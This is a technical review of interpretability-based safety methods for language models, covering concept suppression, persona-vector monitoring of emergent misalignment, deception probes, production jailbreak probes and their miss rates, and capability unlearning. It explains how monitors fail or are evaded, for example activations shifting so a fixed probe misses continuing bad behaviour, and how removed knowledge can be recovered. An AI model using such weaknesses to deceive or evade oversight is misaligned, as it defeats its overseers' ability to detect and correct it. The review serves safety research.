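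Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) presented concept suppression as a way to fix harmful outputs. A developer finds the concepts that drove a harmful output and traces the output to related training documents, then suppresses those concepts while the model runs. In one example, a prompt leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices. In the company's test on harmful prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 80% to 29%.

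Guide Labs compared the result with a Llama base model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. This comparison is relevant to the release announcement's claim that concept control can replace thousands of safety training examples. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that the released version was a base model without instruction tuning, so the high starting rate isn't surprising. The 51-point fall is large, but nearly three in ten responses were still harmful, which is far too many for the intervention to be the only safeguard.

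Such a fall could come from suppressing a harmful concept or from copying a refusal. Suppression weakens the concept and leaves the model to continue without it. To copy a refusal, a developer records the pattern of concept activations while the model refuses one request, then imposes that pattern on other requests. This pushes the model toward refusing, and it could work even if everything the model knows about explosives remained active. The figure of 29% is therefore evidence that developers can remove a harmful concept, but only to the extent that the figure came from suppression.

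Either intervention could also make the model less useful. A model that refused every request would produce no harmful responses, but it would also fail to help with harmless requests. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* found that ordinary steering toward refusal made models refuse harmless prompts too. Conditional steering, which is applied only when the prompt's activations match a chosen category, kept refusals of harmless prompts low.

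Judging Guide Labs' result requires the rate of refusals on harmless prompts and the benchmark scores with the intervention switched on, but the main text of the technical report gives neither. The report's capability benchmarks test the model without any intervention, and its steering benchmark measures how well the model expresses an added concept, not how well it performs with a concept removed.

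The steering results show that knowing a concept's direction isn't enough to control it. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts in Guide Labs' test never activated, however strongly the company pushed the hidden states along their directions. Guide Labs attributed this to the lack of such pushes in training. It then added short training phases that injected a concept and rewarded the model for activating and expressing it. In a trial of these phases, the average score for expressing the concept rose from 1.21 to 1.24 out of 2, and the score for text quality rose from 0.99 to 1.14.

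The new phases trained the model to respond when someone adds a concept, but did not cover suppression, the opposite intervention. According to the technical report, an intervention is valid only if training has prepared the model for it. By that standard, the case for suppression is weaker than the case for adding concepts.

### Leakage through the unlabelled channels

In the example with "fuse", switching off the explosives concept removed half of the score. The other half came from the discovered concept and the residual, and both could carry harmful information in the real model.

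Missed labels make this more likely. If the annotator overlooks a passage about making explosives, the concept term lowers the activation of "explosives" on that passage, and the reconstruction term trains the discovered concepts to represent the subject outside its slot. By contrast, Shilov and colleagues found that with masked training, the reserved parameters absorbed much of what the model learned from unlabelled examples.

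The independence term offers limited protection. It penalises only linear relationships, and it uses averages over batches of text, so a rare and dangerous subject has little effect on it. It also targets duplication, so it does not penalise discovered concepts for carrying information that the labelled concept lacks.

The residual is smaller, accounting for about 12% of the magnitude of the base model's logits on average, though its share could be much higher on particular subjects. Guide Labs kept it because removing it lowered accuracy in a trial at about one billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense sentence completion where guessing scores 25%, accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

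Other labelled concepts can also help to restore a suppressed one. A recipe for explosives draws on chemistry and on the style of step-by-step instructions, and suppressing "explosives" may not affect either. A concept can also encode more than its name suggests, a problem known as concept leakage. The technical report gives the example of a "sports" concept that encodes gender.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs often fed the labelled concepts instead of the model's own predictions to the output during the main training run. This makes the model less able to encode extra information in the activations, but the finished model has to use its predictions.

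To rule out these routes, a developer would have to look through 101,196 discovered concepts and a residual for traces of the target, a search that predictable placement was supposed to make unnecessary.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, argue that information does bypass the known concepts. They gave Steerling-8B 400 descriptions of patients and messages from patients, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. For each case, they changed the activations of the 20 known concepts most closely associated with correct detections of that kind of hazard. The table shows the effect on the cases that physicians wrote.

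| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Setting the hazard concepts to zero worked best of the fixed settings that Basu and colleagues tried, which would be surprising if those concepts helped the model notice hazards. However, the difference from random concepts was not statistically significant. They also found that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, and they suggest that the concepts contribute too little to the output for changing them to matter.

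The test does not support the idea that developers can correct the model through its concepts, but it is only weak evidence that the model bypasses them. Before any intervention, Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. It could barely tell them apart, so there was little knowledge for the concepts to represent.

Chance may also explain much of the table. Basu and colleagues sampled the original answers at random, and apparently did the same for the edited runs. If the model flagged 36% of these hazards at random each time, rerunning it unchanged would correct 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the correct detections. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 31% and lost 62%.

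The low activations are also inconclusive. If 99.92% of the 33,732 concepts have activations below 0.01, about 27 are above it, and the module is designed to use only 32 at a time.

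## Monitoring traits with directions found after training

Guide Labs and Fraser both change how a model trains so that they can read a concept at a known place. A developer can also train a model normally, find a concept's direction once, and keep reading that direction through all later training. *Persona Vectors* (July 2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, takes this approach in two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with traits such as evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination (making up facts). These directions exist before fine-tuning starts, so they already serve part of the purpose that Fraser intends for anchored directions.

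### Computing and following a trait direction

To find a persona vector, a developer gives a model pairs of opposite instructions. For evil, one of the pairs printed in *Steering at the Source* (2026) tells the model to focus on causing suffering, or else to be ethical and helpful. The model answers the same questions under both instructions. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the developer keeps the coherent answers that followed their instruction. The activations at one layer are then averaged over the words of each answer and over all the answers of each kind. As Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, write it, the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

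v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

If the evil answers average (3, 2) and the ethical ones (1.8, 0.4), the difference is (1.2, 1.6), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Subtracting cancels out anything the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, but the difference still includes anything else that the instruction changed, such as tone.

To follow the trait during fine-tuning, the developer runs a fixed set of neutral prompts through each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and measures how far the average activation has moved along v:

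drift = (h̄_now − h̄_start) · v

If the average moves from (2, 1) to (2, 2), the reading rises from 2.0 to 2.8, and the drift is 0.8.

### Predicting misalignment during fine-tuning

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested how well such readings predict behaviour. They fine-tuned four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on seven datasets. Most of the datasets came from research on emergent misalignment and contained material such as harmful medical advice. Before fine-tuning, they extracted directions from each model for seven traits, which were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They kept these directions fixed and measured the drift on 115 neutral prompts every ten steps. Separately, GPT-4o graded the model's answers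 to a standard set of questions, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the graded answers were misaligned.

For each model, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the misalignment rate from the drift, using four of the datasets for calibration. They tested the regressions on the other three, which gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. For comparison, they tried a single evil vector made in the style of Chen and colleagues. AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

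| Readings used | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Evil vector alone | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The evil vector caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The seven traits did better only when their readings were combined by methods that use many decision trees, and the random forest was the most accurate of these. With a linear regression, their AUROC was no higher than the single vector's. Much of the improvement therefore comes from how the readings are combined, and a developer can learn how to combine them only from fine-tuning runs in which some models went wrong. The choice of directions also matters,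 since seven style directions, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints even with a random forest.

Harmless training also moves a model along these directions. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In two of the four models, the harmless answers caused 65% and 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 0.9% of the safe ones, because it used the pattern across the seven traits as well as the total distance.

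The monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four. Because it takes little compute, it is better used to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

The monitor also depended on familiar conditions. All 24 of those runs used bad professional advice, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. When the monitor was recalibrated without any of the advice datasets but with the extreme-sports data added, it missed 7.6%. Without extreme sports as well, it missed 68.0%, apparently because there were then too few examples of misalignment to learn from for most of the models. The main runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The same monitors missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints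 when fine-tuning changed every weight, and they failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning.

Directions from the starting model do work, which is consistent with the results of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). That study chose a small set of persona directions using only the model before fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations after harmful fine-tuning eliminated the misalignment. This supports the guess that late training can change behaviour so quickly because it moves a model along directions that earlier training created.

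### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to keep a model from acquiring a trait. In preventative steering, a developer adds the trait's vector to the residual stream during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose the model would fit the training data best with a sycophancy reading 3 units higher than its current one. Ordinary training changes the weights until the reading rises. If the developer supplies the 3 units, training changes the weights much less, and the reading falls back once the addition stops. Absorption in masked training works by the same logic, with reserved parameters reducing the error that would otherwise train the rest of the network.

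Chen and Arditi later recommended adding the vector during training over subtracting it from a finished model because this preserves accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the effects on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Fine-tuning the models on data that encouraged a trait raised their scores for that trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores when they added the vector during training at the greatest strength they tried.

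| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Prevention was partial, and it hardly worked for hallucination in Llama. General performance held up well. Tang and colleagues report that MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they changed the strength for one trait, although Llama's scores ranged from 58.0% to 62.9% across the experiments with both traits.

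The hallucination vector affected compliance with harmful requests more than it affected hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made the models much more willing to fulfil such requests, and steering with the vector reversed this. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the smaller Qwen model's rate of harmful answers fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. The sycophancy vector had mixed effects. With it, the larger Qwen model complied with 59% of the unsafe requests in another test, XSTest, compared with 42% without steering. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the large ones show that a vector can affect refusals far more than the trait it is named after.

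An anchored direction might have fewer such side effects if training had kept other concepts away from it. It would also be available during pretraining, so a developer could in principle use the same technique then. Nobody has published a test of either idea.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe is meant to judge a particular answer rather than a trait, which describes how a model tends to behave. In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. According to the summary in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the probe for one model separated deceptive responses from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.998. On one dataset, a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary responses missed 4% of deceptive ones. Even with these low error rates, most alarms would be false if deception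 were rare.

The error rates also depend on which responses count as deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a stick insect, whose body misleads observers without any strategy on the insect's part. To call a model's false statement strategic, a labeller has to know what the model would have said in other circumstances. Researchers also often obtain their examples by asking a model to play a dishonest character, and it is unclear whether a model doing this is deceiving anyone.

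One way around the problem is to first find out what the model believes. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers asked models multiple-choice questions in a neutral setting and kept only the questions that the model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint toward a different answer and, if the model switched, labelled the new answer as deceptive. This avoids having to judge intent from the model's words, but the hint might also change what the model believes, which would make the label wrong.

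A probe trained on accurate labels can still learn to detect something other than truth. If every training example comes from a model told to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the one the model was told to give. A probe that detects the answer the model was told to give will then look like a truth detector until the model is told to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends fitting truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts.

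The same difficulties would arise earlier with anchoring and would be harder to fix. A researcher who finds a flaw in the labels can fit a new probe to the same activations, but a model anchored with those labels would need more training.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in public versions of Gemini. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input. The table shows the share of attacks that three detectors missed. The first is a linear probe that averages its score over all the words of a prompt, the second is the design the researchers selected, and the third is Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the prompt.

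| Type of attack | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that escalate | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe failed on long prompts because the many harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 score +10 and the rest score −1, the average is about −1. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a short harmful passage can trigger it however much harmless code surrounds it. The selected probe flagged only 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, but 6.7% of short, harmless questions about security.

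Probes need far less compute than a second language model because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the selected probe was least certain. This combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the uncertainty in that comparison was large.

The monitored model was the same in every row of the table, so only the inputs changed and the model's directions had not moved. Placing the concept in advance would not by itself prevent such failures, because a plain reading along an anchored direction resembles the averaging probe more than the selected one. A developer would still need labelled examples to decide how to combine readings across tokens and where to set the threshold.

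### How far directions drift

Changing the model can move its directions slightly or a lot. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, using the OLMo family of open models. The direction in the base model, before it was trained into a chat assistant, had a cosine of 0.72 or 0.83 with the later ones, depending on the model's size. Across the later stages of training, the direction barely moved, with cosines of at least 0.998. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found a similarly stable direction for refusal in later stages, while the base model had hardly any refusal to measure. But in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), reinforcement learning moved a direction that separates reasoning from memorisation much further, leaving an average cosine of 0.45 with the original.

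A probe can still work after the direction it was trained to read has rotated considerably. If the direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a reading along the old direction retains a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two classes, which is 82% at 35 degrees. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The directions had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027.

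Duan (2026) found much more damage in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, caused such a loss in at most 3.3% of cases. The choice of concept may explain part of the disagreement with Tsatsos. Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, as Tsatsos did, and had large losses in only 8% of cases, while probes for private information had large losses in 57%. Refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared.

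A probe can also start flagging too many harmless prompts while its AUROC stays good. Suppose harmless prompts score around 0, harmful ones around 10, and the alarm is set at 3. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but many more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 18 tests on publicly released model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every test. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts solved the problem without new labels. An anchored probe could need the same correction, since the distribution of scores along a fixed direction can still change.

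### What placement could add

During fine-tuning, developers can already monitor every checkpoint using directions found in the starting model. Placement is more useful during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They found the first vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, because before that the model could not write coherent answers that showed the trait. These early vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the early vectors still steered the finished chat model toward the trait. But they measured the trait poorly, because a movement of one unit along the final direction would register as only about 0.3 along the early one.

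If a researcher extracts a new vector at every checkpoint, a rising reading may mean that the trait has grown or only that the new vector measures it better. The best argument for placement as a monitoring tool is that an anchor would remove this ambiguity by keeping the direction the same from the first checkpoint to the last. It would also need no coherent answers, judge or refitted probe, although someone would still have to label examples for the anchor.

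The reduction in labels may be modest. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that probes on larger models need fewer labels. In a test of true and false statements, a probe on a model with half a billion parameters needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, while a probe on a model with 72 billion parameters needed 240.

A probe can also be reused without changing how models train. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred reference examples. These angles stay the same if a model's whole space rotates. Their probes kept at least 85% of their performance above chance, on average, when moved to different models, and also held up better than ordinary probes after fine-tuning. But they can fail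 badly. Probes that predicted whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct fell to near chance when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model worked well.

### What a fixed reading misses

A reading along v detects only movement along v. In the earlier example, suppose training moves the average activation from (2, 1) to (2.8, 0.4) instead of (2, 2). The activation has moved a full unit, but the reading is 2.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.0, the same as before. If the model now represents the dangerous concept along that other direction, the monitor will miss the change.

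Refusal shows how this could happen in a language model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones with an independently built direction for refusing harmful requests. The average cosine with that direction was 0.70 for refusals of harmful requests but only 0.39 for refusals of harmless ones. An anchor trained on one kind of refusal could miss much of the other. Likewise, an anchor for deception trained on invented facts might not respond when a model misleads someone by leaving facts out.

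Directions found after training can also miss a concept whose representation has moved, as the failures that Nghiem and colleagues reported on unfamiliar runs suggest. But a researcher who refits a probe searches the whole activation again and may find the concept in its new place. Developers could do this with an anchored model too, by occasionally fitting a fresh probe and checking whether it detects anything that the anchored reading misses. This would require some of the refitting that the anchor was meant to avoid. A fixed reading becomes even less reliable if developers also train the model to lower it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models' activations soon changed so that an unchanging probe no longer detected the unwanted behaviour, even though the behaviour continued.

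Published work on anchoring does not yet show how serious this weakness is. Fraser and Wielopolski could watch the latent geometry form during training, but red was in the data from the start. No published anchoring experiment has tested whether the anchored reading can reveal that a model has learned to do something it could not do before, which detecting a dangerous capability would require.

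## Removing harmful concepts that were not placed in advance

A probe can be useful even if it reads only one copy of a concept, but removal has to reach every copy that affects the model's behavior and spare any concepts entangled with the target. In ordinary training, developers don't control how a concept is copied or which other concepts it becomes entangled with. Two recent projects show how selectively concepts can be removed under these conditions. One retrains language models to make harmfulness easier to separate from other concepts, and the other tries to delete facts and skills from finished models.

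### What erasing harmfulness costs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that in a linear setting, developers can erase harmful concepts without affecting harmless uses, but that they cannot do so in general. The 2026 conference version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, makes the same claim in its abstract.

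The linear half of the argument comes from *LEACE*. Consider edits of the form r(x) = Px + b, where x is an activation, P is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. Let Σ be the covariance between the activation and the concept's label, which measures how much each number in the activation rises and falls with the label. After the edit, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess exactly when

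PΣ = 0

If an activation has two numbers, the first representing harmfulness and the second an unrelated topic, Σ points along the first axis. Setting the first number to zero meets the condition and leaves the topic unchanged. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept from the edited activation, so Yang and colleagues' description of the activation as independent of the concept is too strong.

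Four requests about a colleague's computer illustrate how this works. In each request's activation, the first number represents the action (1 for installing, −1 for removing) and the second represents the software (1 for malware, −1 for antivirus).

| Request | Activation | Product of the two numbers | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install malware | (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| Remove antivirus | (−1, −1) | 1 | Yes |
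| Install antivirus | (1, −1) | −1 | No |
| Remove malware | (−1, 1) | −1 | No |

The harmful pair and the harmless pair both average (0, 0), so Σ is zero and the linear method removes nothing. But multiplying each request's two numbers still shows whether it is harmful.

A developer can still erase harmfulness here by setting the second number to zero. Each pair contains one installation and one removal, so the activation no longer indicates which pair a request belongs to. But the model can no longer distinguish removing malware from removing antivirus software. The developer could erase the action instead of the software, but can't erase harmfulness while keeping both.

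The theorem in the 2025 paper is much less encouraging. It assumes only that the activations have finite variance and contain some information about a concept with a fixed set of categories. It measures an edit's distortion as the average squared distance the activations move. According to the theorem, any edit that makes the activations fully independent of the concept distorts them more than replacing them all with their average, unless the edit also makes them all identical.

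The example contradicts this. Replacing all four activations with (0, 0) moves each by a squared distance of 2, while zeroing the second number moves each by only 1. The error is in a step of the proof that assumes an activation independent of harmfulness is the same for every request in a group. In the example, the action is independent of harmfulness but varies within both pairs.

A less severe limit does hold. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that after perfect erasure, the activation can retain at most

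H(X | A)

which is the uncertainty about the activation X that remains for someone who already knows the concept A. The proof assumes a finite number of possible activations, each belonging to only one value of the concept. Four equally likely requests contain two bits of information, and whether a request is harmful accounts for one of them. One bit can therefore survive, and keeping the action alone preserves exactly that much.

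The more closely a concept is tied to information worth keeping, the more of that information erasure removes. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that perfect erasure can preserve everything else if everything else is statistically independent of the concept. They also simulated three hidden factors and gradually increased one factor's dependence on the concept. After erasure, a nonlinear probe predicted the concept no better than chance, however strong the dependence. The two independent factors remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the dependent one gradually disappeared as its dependence increased.

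Their results on real text are also encouraging. They removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies until a classifier could guess it correctly only about 56% of the time, roughly chance for that dataset. Another classifier could still pick the person's profession from 28 options with about 74% accuracy, compared with about 61% for the best earlier method at the same level of erasure.

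Harmfulness is a worse target for removal than gender because it is statistically tied to useful knowledge, such as what defenders need to know about malware. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that tests of concept removal usually check whether unrelated abilities survive, and proposes also checking whether the model can still use the same concept in harmless contexts. Removing harmfulness is most likely to cause a loss on this second check.

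### Making harmfulness easier to separate

Yang and colleagues' remedy is concept concentration, which fine-tunes a model so that simple edits can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the refusals in a training dataset of 10,000 harmful requests and 60,000 helpful instructions. Each rewritten response contains reasoning about the request, a list of the concepts involved and a check of those concepts for anything unsafe, followed by the refusal. To write such an analysis, a model has to recognise harmful content before it starts its reply, and Yang and colleagues expect this to gather harmfulness into a single direction.

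They support this with a derivation for an idealised model that has one output for classifying the request and another for choosing whether to refuse. When training settles,

Cov(h, Z) = (α + γ)w

where h is the activation, Z is the harmfulness label, w is the classifier's weights, and α and γ are constants. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that information about harmfulness concentrates along w. But the covariance with a yes-or-no label is a single vector in any network, and in the malware example it is zero even though the activation determines harmfulness completely. The covariance lines up with w only because the derivation assumes that activations vary about equally in every direction.

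The paper's plots are better evidence. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts separate more clearly from helpful ones after the new training, and disguised harmful prompts lie closer to undisguised ones.

To test the effect on behaviour, Yang and colleagues trained small edits to the activations, using either the original or the rewritten data. LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads, and ReFT changes the hidden state within a small learned subspace. The table compares these edits on Llama-3.1-8B with three methods that didn't use the rewritten data. The plain requests resemble the harmful requests in the training data, while the disguised requests (jailbreaks) include six kinds that the training data didn't cover.

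| Method | Disguised requests that succeeded | Plain requests that succeeded | Maths and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, original data | 44.9% | 2.5% | 43.6% |
| LoFiT, rewritten data | 10.4% | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| ReFT, original data | 44.3% | 6.0% | 43.3% |
| ReFT, rewritten data | 22.4% | 0.7% | 43.5% |
| Conditional steering | 40.5% | 2.0% | 43.9% |
| Affine concept editing | 9.3% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
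| Representation rerouting | 7.8% | 0.0% | 44.1% |

With the original data, both kinds of edit handled plain requests well but failed on nearly half of the disguised ones. The rewritten data cut those failures by half with ReFT and by three quarters with LoFiT, without lowering the average score in maths and coding.

The other methods show what can go wrong with directions found after training. Affine concept editing removes a harmful direction and adds a harmless one, which blocked most attacks but ruined the model's maths and coding. Conditional steering preserved those abilities but let through most of the attacks that LoFiT also missed. Rerouting, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful content, appears to do well on all three measures, but often by producing gibberish. On a set of 2,000 harmful prompts, 39% of its outputs were malformed.

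Rewriting the data also improved results in other models. With LoFiT, the success rate of disguised requests fell from 40% to 17% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 38% to 19% in Gemma-2-9B and from 33% to 12% in Mistral-7B. The success rate of plain requests rose slightly in Mistral, from 0.7% to 2.5%.

Maths and ordinary coding are easy tests of selectivity because they have little to do with harmful requests. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous are a harder test. With the rewritten data, the Qwen model still refused 21.2% of 250 such prompts, but this was down from 32.8%, so it got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

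Some of the gains may not depend much on the geometry of the activations. A model trained on the rewritten data writes an analysis before it answers, and this extra reasoning alone could make it more careful. When Yang and colleagues replaced the specific concepts in the analyses with one generic warning, every kind of attack succeeded more often, so the content of the analysis matters. But their tables don't include a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same rewritten data, without edits to its activations, which would separate the two explanations.

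The comparison with Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B is also less favourable than the averages suggest. Disguised requests succeeded 10.5% of the time against the model trained on rewritten data. Yang and colleagues report an average of 17.7% for Meta's version, but their rates for the six kinds of disguise average 14.8%. Meta's version did worse overall only because of requests disguised as programming tasks, which succeeded 68.5% of the time against it and 36% against the model trained on rewritten data. On the other five kinds, Meta's version did slightly better, with an average of 4.1% of requests succeeding compared with 5.4%.

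### Separable but not placed

Concept concentration changes how a model represents harmfulness but doesn't set the location of that representation in advance. Unlike Fraser and Wielopolski, Yang and colleagues have to examine the trained model to find where harmful and harmless prompts separate, and a second training run could separate them along a different direction. Their method therefore isn't predictable placement, though it shares the goal of keeping harmfulness separate from other concepts.

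It also doesn't erase harmfulness in the sense of the theorem. Yang and colleagues measured whether models gave unsafe answers, not whether anyone could still read harmfulness from the activations. The training teaches models to name harmful concepts, so it probably makes harmfulness easier to read, which could help a monitor.

Choosing the direction would not remove the limit on erasure. Suppose training adds a third number for harmfulness to the activations in the malware example, so that a request to install malware becomes (1, 1, 1). Setting the third number to zero gives (1, 1, 0), and a later layer could still compute from the action and the software that the request is harmful. Erasing harmfulness completely would again require losing information about either the action or the software.

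The edit could still change the model's behaviour if later layers rely on the third number and don't recalculate it. The model would then keep both useful facts because the erasure is incomplete. For a concept that combines other concepts, a developer may have to choose between a selective intervention and a complete one.

### Deleting a capability from a finished model

Refusing a request leaves the knowledge behind it in the weights. This is a particular problem for models with public weights, because users can alter them to remove the refusals. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for a way to delete the knowledge itself, and set three requirements for it:

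- A developer can apply it to a finished model, after an evaluation has found a dangerous capability.
- The removal withstands fine-tuning and direct edits intended to restore the capability.
- Other skills survive, including neighbouring ones with legitimate uses.

Their formal version limits both the damage to other skills and the model's highest score on the target across every attack within a fixed budget and every way of asking. Removal fails if the model still gives the right answers in even one question format.

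Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, including Perl programming and facts about geography and film directors. They tested public models with between 67 million and 8 billion parameters. No method met all three requirements.

### Facts that survive in other question formats

Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about geography, and to give a plausible wrong answer if someone disabled the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. Proud and Fram then took possible answers from a much smaller model and asked the copies whether each one was correct. When the right answer was on the list, the copies chose it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the original model. The training changed what the model would say but left most of its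 knowledge intact.

An attacker might not have gained much from this, though. Across all 159 questions, including those where the right answer was missing from the list, the trained copies were right 83.7% of the time, while the smaller model's most common answer was right 85.2% of the time. The experiment shows that the facts were still in the trained copies, but an attacker could have found easy facts like these without the copies.

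RMU, which scrambles a model's internal states on the target subject, gave a similar result. At the deepest layer Proud and Fram tried, the edits reduced the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions to between 47% and 60%. When they instead ranked the answers by how likely the models were to respond "Yes" to each, the models chose correctly every time. All 24 versions of this edit, at any depth, also damaged other abilities more than the limits allowed.

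Researchers had already found that unlearning methods can hide knowledge without removing it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several common methods on knowledge from pretraining, in cases where the model had kept its other abilities. For every method, an attack recovered at least 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods suppress a model's outputs while its hidden states retain the knowledge.

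Selective Gradient Masking made harmful concepts about as hard to relearn as filtering the training data did, but Proud and Fram's methods all had to start from a model that had already learned the concept they were meant to remove.

### Broad edits and narrow edits

Removing skills failed in a different way from removing facts. Proud and Fram tried to use RMU to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write working Perl without lowering its success rate in either Python or Bash by more than 10 percentage points.

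When Proud and Fram edited all 36 layers, the model's performance declined slowly and then collapsed. In one closely monitored run, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, after more than 360 steps of gradual decline. A developer would have little chance of stopping at the right moment. In five more runs, they tried to stop training automatically once enough Perl was gone, but three damaged Bash too much before reaching that point. Adding Bash to the material the model was supposed to retain didn't help, as all five runs in a new set damaged Bash too much before removing enough Perl.

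Editing a single layer did much less damage to other skills. In all five runs, Proud and Fram found a checkpoint with enough Perl removed and the other measured skills within their limits. But fine-tuning on only eight examples restored at least half of the lost Perl performance in every run. Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language, so most of the skill had almost certainly survived the edit.

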